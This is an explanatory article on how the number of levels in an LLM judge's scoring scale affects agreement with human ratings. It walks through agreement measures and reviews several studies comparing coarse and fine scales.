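# Fine and coarse scoring scales in LLM judges and their agreement with human preference

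## How a language model scores an answer and how agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, usually one that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In the simplest setup, called single-score judgment or pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it one overall score. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In multi-criterion scoring, the judge rates several qualities separately or answers a list of yes/no questions, and a formula combines the results.

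Asking a judge for a single score requires choosing a scale, and 0 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 are all common. A finer scale can record smaller differences between answers, but it may also add noise if people would see no difference between an answer scored 71 and one scored 74. Researchers disagree about whether finer scales lower a judge's agreement with people, compared with coarser scales, pairwise comparisons or separate criteria. Their experiments give conflicting results, partly because they measure agreement in different ways.

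The choice of scale has practical consequences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives each chatbot the average of 160 judge scores, so a scale that blurs small differences could tie two models or rank them in the wrong order. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers filter training data by having a judge score every candidate answer, then training on the top fraction. When many candidates share the top score, the developer ends up choosing among them at random. A company that tracks its product's quality with judge scores also needs a 7 to represent the same quality in March as it did in January.

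### From prompt to score

The prompt that Gondara and colleagues use for a 0-100 score is about as short as such prompts get. Condensed and reworded, it comes to this:

> Rate how good this response to an instruction is from 0 (unusable) to 100 (flawless), considering helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity. Instruction: [text]. Response: [text]. Output only the number.

The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a value $z$ for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the values for the allowed scores into probabilities:

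$$p(s) = \frac{e^{z_s/T}}{\sum_{r} e^{z_r/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) mostly uses scores from 1 to 9, which are all single digits. On a 0-100 scale, some models split "85" into two tokens, and its probability is then the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "5" coming next.

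Suppose the judge gives an answer a 5% probability of scoring 6, 40% of scoring 7, 35% of scoring 8 and 20% of scoring 9. These probabilities are the answer's score distribution. Greedy decoding outputs the most probable score, the mode, which is 7. Sampling at temperature 1 draws a score at random from this distribution, so on average the same answer gets a 7 in two runs out of five and a 9 in one. A developer with access to the probabilities can also use them to compute a weighted average of the scores, which is 7.7 here.

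Published studies differ in how they obtain a score from the judge. Gondara and colleagues decode greedily and switch the model's reasoning off. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sample at temperature 1, so part of the variation in their scores comes from random sampling. For their 1-10 scale, Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to write a short explanation before the rating, so the score distribution depends on that explanation.

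### Range, levels and effective levels

Papers use "scale" for properties that can vary independently. The numeric range is the pair of endpoints, such as 0 and 5 or 0 and 100. Granularity, as *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) defines it, is the number of distinct scores, or levels, a judge can give. Whole numbers from 0 to 10 and whole numbers from -5 to 5 have different endpoints but 11 levels each. Stureborg and colleagues also raised the number of levels from 5 to 13 on nearly the same range by keeping a 1-5 rating but letting the judge call it "weak" or "strong", which lowered or raised the score by a third of a point. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the range further into its width, offset, symmetry and endpoint placement.

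Li and colleagues compared 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100 scales but allowed fractions on all of them, so a judge could answer 3.7 on the 0-5 scale. Their experiment therefore tests the numeric range and is much weaker evidence about the number of levels, although readers may assume that a 0-5 scale has only six.

Range and allowed levels still leave open how finely a judge sorts answers in practice, because a judge with 101 allowed scores may give 85 most of the time. Effective levels are the scores a judge uses often enough to separate answers. To count them, Gondara and colleagues take the share $q_i$ of all answers that get score $i$. Two answers drawn at random tie with probability $\sum q_i^2$, and the effective number of levels is the inverse:

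$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

The effective number of levels, $1/\sum q_i^2$, is the number that would produce the same rate of ties if the judge used them all equally often. Suppose a judge on a 0-100 scale gives 80 to 40% of answers, 85 to 30%, 90 to 20% and 70 to 10%. The squared shares sum to 0.30, which gives 3.3 effective levels, compared with 4 emitted and 101 allowed. Gondara and colleagues also report a version based on Shannon entropy, $\exp(-\sum q_i \ln q_i)$, which gives rare scores a little more weight and comes to 3.6 here. Counting the emitted scores works badly on real data, because a score that appears twice in 15,000 judgments counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. The shares $q_i$ describe a whole pool of answers, unlike the score distribution, which belongs to a single answer.

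### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person and two judges score the same five answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Person | Lenient judge | Close judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The lenient judge adds five points to everything. The close judge matches the person except on answer D. Which of them agrees better with the person depends entirely on the measure:

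| Measure | Lenient judge | Close judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise accuracy, half credit for ties | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.17 | 0.96 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the model and the person give the same score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this percentage agreement and gives it as the basic measure. Some of this agreement can be due to chance. Two raters who each choose "good" or "bad" at random, with equal probability, will match half the time on average.

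Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of matches, and $p_e$ is the rate to expect from raters who hand out the same mix of scores at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the close judge, $p_o$ is 0.8 and $p_e$ is 0.2, so kappa is 0.75. Plain kappa counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by six. Weighted kappa penalizes larger misses more, usually by the square of the distance, and is 0.96 for the close judge and 0.14 for the lenient one. All of these measures need both raters' scores to be on the same scale. If people rated from 1 to 5 and the judge from 0 to 100, someone has to convert one set of scores first, and the conversion affects the result.

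Rank correlations avoid that problem by ignoring the numbers and looking only at order. Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same answer ahead and discordant if they disagree. Five answers make ten pairs, and the lenient judge gets all ten right. The complications start with ties, two answers with the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list the variants in use, of which two matter most here. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, $T_h$ pairs that only the human ties, $T_m$ pairs that only the judge ties, and $N$ pairs in all:

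$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{N} \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

The close judge has nine concordant pairs and one tie, so $\tau_a$ is 0.90 and $\tau_b$ is 0.95. The two differ because the denominator of $\tau_b$ shrinks as the judge ties more pairs. Gondara and colleagues show why this can mislead someone who filters data. If a person ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c, then $\tau_a$ is 0.67 and $\tau_b$ is about 0.82. Yet a developer who picks at random between the two accepted answers gets a only half the time.

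A tie can also be correct, when the person finds the two answers equally good, but neither version of tau gives credit for this. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong, because it gives different scores to answers that the person tied. The two scorers' tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy measure, the share of all pairs that a scorer correctly orders or correctly ties, which is 0.93 for the first scorer and 0.60 for the second. They also point out that tau-b is undefined for a question if a scorer gives every answer the same score. In practice, averages skip such questions, so a scorer can raise its result by tying all the answers to a hard question.

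Many papers report two older statistics alongside tau. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's is the same calculation on their ranks. Both equal 1 for the lenient judge.

Much human data consists of votes between two answers, without numerical scores. To measure pairwise accuracy on this data, the researcher scores both answers with the judge and checks whether the one people preferred got the higher score. Wang and colleagues give 1 point for the right winner, 0.5 if the judge's scores tie, and 0 for the wrong winner. Breaking the judge's ties with a coin flip would give the same accuracy on average. When the human votes contain no ties, this accuracy equals $(\tau_a + 1)/2$, a rescaled tau-a.

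Some authors leave ties out instead. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first-turn answers in their data, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. A judge's agreement figure should therefore be reported alongside a human figure calculated the same way.

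Measured agreement also depends on whether a researcher computes the correlation over all answers at once, separately within each question, or over whole models after averaging their scores. Averaging cancels much of the random error in single scores, so a judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one answer. For filtering answers to the same question, the within-question correlation is the relevant one.

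### Absolute agreement

None of the rank measures registers that the lenient judge is five points too high. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, does. Li and colleagues treat each score as an overall mean plus an effect of the answer, an effect of the rater and an error. From a table of $n$ answers and $k$ raters they compute three mean squares: $V_a$ for the variation between answers, $V_r$ for the variation between raters and $V_e$ for what remains. Absolute agreement for a single rater is

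$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_a - V_e}{V_a + k\,(V_r - V_e)/n + (k-1)\,V_e}$$

For the person and the lenient judge, $V_a$ is 5, $V_e$ is 0 and $V_r$ is 62.5, so the ICC is 5 / (5 + 25), or 0.17, even though the two put the answers in the same order. The ICC also falls when one rater spreads scores widely and the other bunches them together. To compare judges with people, Li and colleagues use two columns, the average score of twelve human raters and the judge's score, so their ICC measures agreement with the panel's average, not with an individual. They also report a simpler measure, the average distance between the two columns as a fraction of the range, which is 0.50 for the lenient judge and 0.02 for the close one.

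A judge's leniency matters when answers must meet a fixed threshold. If a company publishes every answer that scores at least 5, the person in the example passes one answer and the lenient judge passes all five. The lenient judge still picks the best of the five correctly.

A correlation coefficient doesn't measure how far a judge's scores are above or below human scores, and in real judges these gaps can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model scores with human scores on essays from ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human level and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. The judges also compressed the scale, on average scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

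### The human data

Much of the human data used in these comparisons comes from three datasets. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts and five crowd workers rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the crowd workers', so results on SummEval depend on which group's ratings researchers use. Stureborg and colleagues, for example, use the experts' ratings.

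MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, answers by six models, and about 3,000 votes between pairs of answers from 58 labelers, mostly graduate students. The labelers chose between answers instead of scoring them, so researchers must convert a judge's scores for single answers into preferences before comparing them with the votes. Of 1,814 pairs, Wang and colleagues keep only the 1,132 on which the voters were unanimous, which removes the closest comparisons.

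*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts across chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer that a human had verified. Many of these answer pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, so accuracy on RewardBench partly measures whether a judge can spot errors, which is not quite the same as sharing people's taste. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new human-written prompts and is harder, with scores about 20 points lower on average.

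Some studies have no human scores. Gondara and colleagues compare their judges' scores with GPT-4's ratings, so they avoid the word "accuracy". Their results provide direct evidence about ties and effective levels, but only indirect evidence about agreement with people.

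## The case for scales with few levels

The argument for coarse scales is that raters may not be able to make fine distinctions. If neither people nor models can reliably tell an answer worth 6 from one worth 7, they have to choose between the two scores arbitrarily, so a person and an LLM judge will disagree more often than necessary. Merging the two levels removes that noise without losing any information. MeasuringU, a company that researches user surveys, has heard the same concern about eleven-point satisfaction scales.

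Merging levels still leaves borderline cases. Most answers are clear on a pass/fail scale, but raters can disagree about an answer near the line, and that disagreement spans the whole scale. So the case for few levels depends on evidence about how much raters disagree at each granularity.

### Practitioners' advice

Much of the advice to use few levels comes from engineers who build products on language models. In hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain argues that annotators interpret adjacent points such as 3 and 4 differently and choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions. A pass/fail question forces them to decide and takes less time. To track gradual improvement, Husain suggests several yes/no checks, such as whether an answer contains each of five expected facts. Willison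 (2024), in *30th October 2024*, summarizes an earlier version of this advice, in which a domain expert says whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique to explain each verdict and record the nuance that a yes or no leaves out.

Husain also argues that a 1-5 scale takes a larger sample to detect a difference, but it takes a smaller one when raters can use the scale properly. If quality follows a bell curve and a new version of a product raises it slightly, averages on a well-spaced five-level scale keep about 92% of the statistical information about that rise. The share of answers above the midpoint keeps about 64% ($2/\pi$), so pass/fail scoring needs roughly 1.4 times as many answers to detect the rise. Husain can still be right if the extra levels add enough noise to outweigh this advantage, but the hamel.dev post has no data on that.

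In the first test by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, Jolley and a co-author misspelled a known share of the words in each passage. They asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral 8x7B to score that share from 0 to 10, so that 30% misspelled should get a 3. GPT-4's median score was 10 for every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. In a similar test on the share of sad sentences, its median was 10 for every passage above 30%. The scores from Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, came closest to increasing linearly with the share. Claude's scores varied widely from trial to trial, and it gave some passages with 80% of their words misspelled scores between 1 and 4.

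No person rated these passages, so the test doesn't directly measure agreement with people. Under the argument for coarse scales, a judge that can't tell a 6 from a 7 should scatter its scores between them. GPT-4's scores were instead tightly bunched at the wrong value, so Claude's scatter fits the argument better. Asking GPT-4 whether a passage contains many spelling errors would presumably have produced a "yes" for all the same passages and recovered none of the lost differences.

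Arize's advice is milder than Husain's. Its documentation page *evaluation types* recommends categories over numeric scores for production systems, especially more than two categories. Arize published a follow-up with newer models in September 2025. According to Plushcap's *arize testing binary vs score evals on the latest models*, a summary of that post, GPT-5-nano and other models scored somewhat more consistently than the earlier ones, but their numeric scores still fell into broad bands. Binary verdicts and letter grades were steadier and less sensitive. Any coarse scale would produce some of that steadiness, even with a poor judge, since a judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent.

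*Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (Wu, June 2025), a post from the grocery delivery company Instacart, describes a judge that scores each customer-support chat with true/false questions, grouped under headings such as answer correctness and efficiency. Wu writes that binary scoring was more consistent than a 1-10 scale, matched human judgment more closely, and took less work on the prompts. The post gives no sample size or agreement figures for this comparison. It reports accuracy only for the binary questions, which was nearly perfect on professionalism and over 90% on questions that require knowledge of how Instacart works.

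Instacart's staff repeatedly compared the binary verdicts with human ones and rewrote the criteria until the two matched. Wu doesn't mention refining the 1-10 version this way, and that difference could explain some of the gap. Even with two levels, the models often judged conciseness more strictly than people did. Instacart also adds up the true/false answers for each chat, so the total its managers follow has many more than two levels.

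### Three ranges, twelve people and six judges

Li and colleagues collected human scores on more than one scale, which these posts lack. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, with the items in a new random order each time. The items came in equal parts from MT-Bench, SummEval, STS-B (how similar two sentences are), ToxiGen (how toxic a text is), TruthfulQA (how truthful an answer is) and MoralChoice (how sound a decision in a moral dilemma is). The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

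Changing the range changed the judges' verdicts. Li and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared each judge with itself across the three ranges, this time on all 5,497 items in their data. A judge that held the same opinions whatever the range would have an ICC close to 1. The average ICC was 0.958 on MoralChoice but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was 0.479.

On the 150 items with human scores, agreement between people and judges was highest on 0-5 and lowest on 0-10:

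| Measure | 0-5 | 0-10 | 0-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with judges (ICC) | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average distance, share of range | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Reliability of the human panel (ICC) | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the judge panel (ICC) | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The figures for agreement between people and judges compare the average score from twelve people with the average score from six models. Agreement was lower for individual models. On the 0-5 scale, GPT-4o agreed best, at 0.816, and Mistral 7B reached 0.596.

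The winning range also depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | 0-5 | 0-10 | 0-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| MoralChoice | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

The 0-10 range did best on MT-Bench, the benchmark most like everyday chatbot grading, but worst overall. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek had their highest ICC on 0-5, Gemini and Mistral on 0-100, and Llama tied. Average distance from the human score was smallest on 0-5 for only two of the six judges, Qwen and DeepSeek.

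Li and colleagues also checked whether random sampling had produced this order by rerunning Llama and Gemini at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The 0-5 range came first in five of the eight comparisons and tied in a sixth, and they conclude that the order is relatively stable. But Gemini's ICC on the same 0-100 scale rose from 0.704 at temperature 0.7 to 0.784 at temperature 1. That difference of 0.08 is larger than the gap of 0.048 between the best and worst ranges in the pooled results. The pooled figures average six judges and should be steadier than Gemini's alone, but the gap of 0.013 between 0-5 and 0-100 is still very small by comparison.

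Small samples add to the uncertainty, especially within single benchmarks. By the usual approximation for a correlation, an ICC of 0.57 from 25 items has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.78. The comparison between ranges is somewhat more precise than that, because people and judges scored the same items on all three. But the results within each benchmark are still too noisy to show that MT-Bench needs a different range from SummEval.

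### Levels, range and the human side of the dip

Li and colleagues nominally allowed fractions on every range, but only their MT-Bench and SummEval judge prompts mention decimals. The other four just ask for a single number. Li and colleagues print twelve example items with their scores, all on the 0-5 range. The model's score has a decimal part in the four examples from MT-Bench and SummEval and is a whole number in the eight from the other benchmarks.

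If that pattern holds for the rest of the data, the judges used at most six levels on 0-5 for four of the benchmarks, so the experiment partly tested granularity as well as range. The average lead of 0-5 over 0-100 was 0.03 on those four benchmarks and also on the two where the judges used decimals. If having fewer levels helped, the lead should have been larger on the four.

The order of the three ranges also fits the argument poorly, because agreement with humans fell from 0-5 to 0-10 and then nearly recovered at 0-100. If a finer scale adds arbitrary choices, agreement should have fallen at both steps. The judges also agreed with each other least on the 0-5 range. On MT-Bench the reliability of the judge panel was 0.632 on 0-5, 0.678 on 0-10 and 0.684 on 0-100, and on SummEval it was also lowest on 0-5.

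A likelier explanation for the dip at 0-10 lies at least partly with the people. They rescored every item on every range, so both sides of the comparison changed. The judge panel was slightly more reliable on 0-10 than on the other ranges, and the human panel was less reliable. Li and colleagues' breakdown by gender narrows this down further:

| Range | Judges with men | Judges with women | Reliability of the men's panel | Reliability of the women's panel |
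|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5 | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| 0-10 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.932 |
| 0-100 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.898 | 0.920 |

On the 0-10 scale, the men agreed less with the judges and with each other, while the women's agreement with each other hardly changed. The study had six men, so one or two who used the scale unusually could have produced most of this drop. A general difficulty in telling 6 from 7 seems unlikely to affect only the men and then disappear on a scale with ten times the range. The judges may have caused the smaller dip in the women's results, from 0.831 to 0.805.

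The title of Li and colleagues' paper names 0-5 as the scale with the highest alignment. That is accurate for their pooled data, but it is weak evidence for fewer levels. A cleaner design would hold one set of human scores fixed and change only the judge's scale.

### Three groups on a ten-point scale

In *ELITR-Bench*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2024) looked at how many levels of quality a judge's scores distinguish. Their benchmark tests how well models answer questions about long meeting transcripts. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10, using a written description of each level. To check the judge, one of the researchers used the same descriptions to score three models' answers to 130 questions (390 answers in total). Ten crowd workers also scored the answers.

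Thonet and colleagues grouped the answers by the researcher's score, from 1 to 10, and looked at GPT-4's scores in each group. GPT-4's scores formed three clusters, corresponding to researcher scores of 1-2, 3-5 and 6-10. So GPT-4 gave about the same scores to answers the researcher scored 6 as to those the researcher scored 10. Thonet and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could distinguish only three levels of quality, and they question the common practice of using 5-point and 10-point scales with LLM judges.

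Yet GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the researcher's, which sounds too high for a judge that blurs half the scale. In fact the two findings are compatible. Imagine a judge that always puts an answer in the right cluster and gives it that cluster's average score: 1.5, 4 or 8. If the researcher used all ten scores equally often, the researcher's scores would have a variance of 8.25, and the judge's would have a variance of 7.0. The correlation would be

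$$\sqrt{7.0/8.25} \approx 0.92$$

A judge can therefore miss every distinction within the three clusters and still correlate very well with a person. This supports coarse scales in one respect, because a good three-level scale would reduce the correlation only slightly. It also means a high correlation is poor evidence that a judge uses ten levels well.

The experiment doesn't show that the ten-point scale did harm. Thonet and colleagues never asked GPT-4 to score the same answers from 1 to 3, and with only three options it might not group them the same way. Strong models' scores also tend to fall in the widest cluster, from 6 to 10. The researcher gave GPT-4's own answers an average of 7.93. A judge that can't separate a 6 from a 10 is therefore a poor tool for comparing the best systems, and a three-point scale would have the same problem.

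The crowd workers' scores rose much more evenly with the researcher's, which Thonet and colleagues take as a sign that people can use the ten levels. But they compared an average of ten crowd workers with a single judge. Averaging cancels individual errors, so one crowd worker's scores might have clustered too.

The judge in this experiment was a GPT-4 version from June 2023, but researchers still cite the result when they choose a scale. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, give it as their reason for having a judge score answers 0, 1 or 2. They compared three systems on 32 questions about a series of meetings. Even with this coarse scale, the judge and the one human rater agreed on the best system but not on the order of the other two. The researchers did not try a finer scale.

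### Research on human raters

For about a century, psychologists have asked how many options a rating scale should have, without reaching a consensus, as Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues noted in 2009. Their results give limited support to coarse scales and almost none to binary ones.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people to rate a store or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 options and a 101-point scale in a different format. Scales with two, three or four options did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and power to discriminate. Results improved up to about seven options. Above ten, people's ratings tended to be less consistent when they answered the questions again, as advocates of coarse scales would predict. MeasuringU also reports a significant loss of reliability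 and validity with three options or fewer.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the number of response categories*, reached a similar recommendation from simulated answers to a 30-item questionnaire. They advise at least four options and found little gain beyond seven. They also warn that extra options may introduce new measurement error if people have trouble telling them apart. This is the general argument for coarse scales, but a simulation can't establish how many options people can tell apart, because the researchers set the simulated respondents' limits.

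Each item in a 30-item questionnaire can also be coarser than a judge's single score, because the item scores are added together. Thirty questions with four options each give 91 possible totals, while a single question gives only four.

Dawes (2008) compared 5-, 7- and 10-point scales. According to a summary in INEVA en acción, a Puerto Rican bulletin on educational assessment, the spread and shape of the scores didn't differ between the three scales, and people used more options when the scale offered more. After conversion to a common range, scores were higher on the 5- and 7-point scales than on the 10-point scale. If people in Li and colleagues' study also scored a little lower on 0-10 and the judges didn't, this could have contributed to the dip, because such a shift would lower the ICC.

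Other work on human ratings favors finer scales. Li and colleagues themselves cite *RankME* (2018), by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, and a 2019 review of human evaluation practice by van der Lee and colleagues, for the finding that people rate computer-generated text more consistently on continuous or fine scales than on coarse ones. *RankME* doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because raters using its continuous scale also saw several texts side by side.

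The research on people is consistent with a scale of between four and ten levels. In whole numbers, a 0-5 scale has six levels and a 0-10 scale has eleven, just above that range, while pass/fail is well below it with two. It is unclear how far these limits apply to language models. Stureborg and colleagues, for instance, found the opposite of what advocates of coarse scales expect.

### Judges released in 2026

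Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, come closer to the cleaner design. They tested ten reasoning models, most of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. People rated 501 short texts for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, always from 1 to 7, with ten ratings per text for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. The judges then scored the same texts on four scales, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1-7 range. The human reference therefore stayed the same throughout. The errors below are average distances from the human mean, in points on the 1-7 scale, across all ten models and three prompts of different lengths:

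| Judge's scale | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| -3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The finer scales did better on both tasks, even though the human raters had used a seven-point scale. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because a mean of ten or fifteen human ratings can be 4.6, and a judge that has to choose between 4 and 5 can't match it.

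The size of this rounding penalty is easy to estimate. Rounding to whole points adds an error spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, which has a variance of 1/12. If a judge's other errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.33 on the 0-100 scale corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.41. Adding the rounding gives

$$\sqrt{0.41^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.50$$

which corresponds to an average error of 0.40. The judges' actual error on the 1-7 scale was 0.41. For toxicity the same calculation predicts 0.59, and the actual error was 0.61. So rounding accounts for most of the difference. The scores look like the same underlying estimates, recorded more coarsely on the shorter scale. Had the other 94 levels added much arbitrary variation, the 0-100 scale would have lost its advantage.

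The two seven-level scales differ only in their endpoints, and for toxicity the choice of endpoints mattered more than the number of levels. On the -3 to 3 scale, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that a zero in the middle reads as "neutral", when it should mean moderately toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

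Some judges may still do better with fewer levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three models on the seven-level sentiment scales and between eighth and tenth on 0-100. The results from both tasks may not carry over to an overall grade for a long answer, because each task concerns one narrow quality of a short text. In Li and colleagues' data, agreement was high for toxicity and sentence similarity but much lower for summaries and chatbot answers.

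Vaugrante and Hagendorff used binary verdicts in a second experiment, though not for sentiment or toxicity. The same ten models marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, given the right answer. They were 96.5% accurate on average, measured against labels that came mostly from the judges' own majority vote. With a short prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, and with a long, detailed prompt this fell to 52%. On the questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' errors were all false acceptances and others' were all false rejections. Judges still differ in leniency on a two-level scale because they draw the line between pass and fail in different places, so a developer who switches to pass/fail still has to check that line against human verdicts.

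## The case for scales with more levels

On a coarse scale, a judge can give the same score to answers it could tell apart. A pass/fail judge passes both a good answer and a slightly better one, and a judge with five levels may give both a 4. A developer who wants the better of the two then has to pick at random.

The extra distinctions on a finer scale can be useful even if they are unreliable. When people see a difference between answers that the judge used to tie, extra levels improve the ordering if the judge gets more than half of the newly separated pairs right. For example, a judge that put the better answer first in only 60% of those pairs would still do better than picking at random, which is right 50% of the time.

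Deutsch and colleagues found in data from a 2022 evaluation of machine-translation metrics that a GPT-4 judge gave the same score to both translations of a sentence in 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Two metrics trained to output decimal scores tied at most 1.3% of pairs. But expert translators also tied 42% to 53% of the pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Many ties are therefore correct, and a judge that never ties will disagree with people on those pairs.

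### GPT-4 on scales with 5 to 100 levels

Stureborg and colleagues ran an early direct test. They asked GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, to rate SummEval's news summaries on the dataset's four qualities, and compared its ratings with the experts' using Kendall's tau. The judge gave whole numbers on the 1-5, 1-10 and 1-100 scales, so the number of levels really changed, unlike in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which allowed fractions on every range. The figures below are averages over the four qualities:

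| Judge's scale | Levels | One score, temperature 0 | Average of ten scores, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1-5 with "weak" or "strong" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1-5 in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1-10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1-100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With one score per summary, the 1-10 scale did best on average and beat the 1-5 scale on all four qualities. The largest gain was on relevance, from 0.337 to 0.462. The 1-100 scale lost nearly all of that gain, at 0.339, and also did worse than 1-10 on fluency. It was almost level with 1-10 on factual consistency and slightly better on coherence, at 0.463 against 0.450. The effect of the extra 90 levels therefore varied by quality, and Stureborg and colleagues have no explanation for the differences.

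The two 13-level variants cover nearly the same range and differ mainly in how the judge writes the score, such as "weak 4" in one and 3.67 in the other. The numeric version did better by 0.044, about the same margin by which the 1-10 scale beat the 1-100 scale. The way a score is written can therefore matter as much as a tenfold change in the number of levels.

Stureborg and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's judgments stayed the same across scales. They grouped the scores from the longer scales into five bins and compared them with the 1-5 ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.597 between 1-5 and 1-10, about the same as between repeated samples of one prompt (0.587), but only 0.439 between 1-5 and 1-100. Some of that drop may come from the binning, because most of GPT-4's scores fell between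 70 and 100, with a few numbers such as 90 and 95 heavily overused. Still, moving to 1-10 seems to have produced much the same judgments in finer steps, while moving to 1-100 may have changed the judgments.

### The averaged scores and the choice of tau

Averaging the runs also added levels. Ten whole-number scores from 1 to 5 have 41 possible averages, and ten scores from 1 to 100 have 991. Averaging raised the correlation on the 1-5 scale but lowered it on the 1-10 scale, from 0.428 to 0.389. Stureborg and colleagues conclude that more granularity generally helps coarse scales and harms fine ones, but they acknowledge that the change in temperature may be responsible.

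Sampling error could well have affected the scale comparison, because an average of ten random draws still contains some. For the example answer in the first section, with a mean score of 7.7, the standard error is about 0.27 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two close answers. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5, which always averaged ten outputs, Stureborg and colleagues found that higher temperatures steadily lowered the correlation when the model gave its score without reasoning first. The prompts in the scale comparison also put the score first.

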